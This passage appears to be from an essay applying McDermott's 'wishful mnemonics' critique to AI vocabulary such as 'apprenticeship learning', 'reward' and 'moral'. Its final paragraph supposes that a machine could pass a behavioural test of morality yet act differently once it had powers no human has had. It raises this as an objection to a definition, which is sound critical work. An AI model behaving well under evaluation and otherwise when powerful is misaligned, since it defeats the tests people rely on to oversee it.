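Computer scientists have argued for decades about whether words from human life mislead people about programs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked what he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, he writes, is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. He recommends calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces this passage, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had quoted in her list of fallacies about AI.

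*Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind." If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program stores only that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive.

The argument that machines can acquire values as apprentices do because they undergo "apprenticeship learning" depends on the algorithm's name. If Abbeel and Ng had called it G0034, nobody would draw that conclusion from the premise that machines undergo G0034. The change of name would not affect their proof, which is about the distance between two lists of averages, nor would it affect Russell's case for inferring preferences from behaviour or Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to that case.

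The same test could apply to other words in this field. The "expert" in one of the 2004 recordings was a researcher trying to hit other cars, and the "reward" was a number that gave nobody pleasure. "Learning" is more accurate, because a program that gets better at a task with more data is doing part of what people mean by the word. Showing that the program has understood anything, or could use the lesson elsewhere, requires separate evidence.

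People usually defend words like "apprenticeship" by saying that they are harmless once researchers have defined them. Physicists say that a person who holds a heavy suitcase motionless does no work on it, but they still know that the person's arms get tired. Kasenberg and colleagues write about "apprenticeship learning" in care robots, but their argument doesn't depend on the robots resembling human apprentices.

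Berberich and Diepold defend their use of "moral" in the same way. They use the word functionally, as AI researchers use "intelligence", and are willing to call a machine moral if people cannot distinguish its moral behaviour from a human's. But later in the paper they argue that a machine with the virtue of temperance would never want to improve itself without limit. They add that it would not want to give up its temperance, because temperance would be part of its character. A machine could pass their behavioural test and still act differently once it had powers that no human has had. Their prediction requires temperance in the full human sense, which their definition of "moral" does not.
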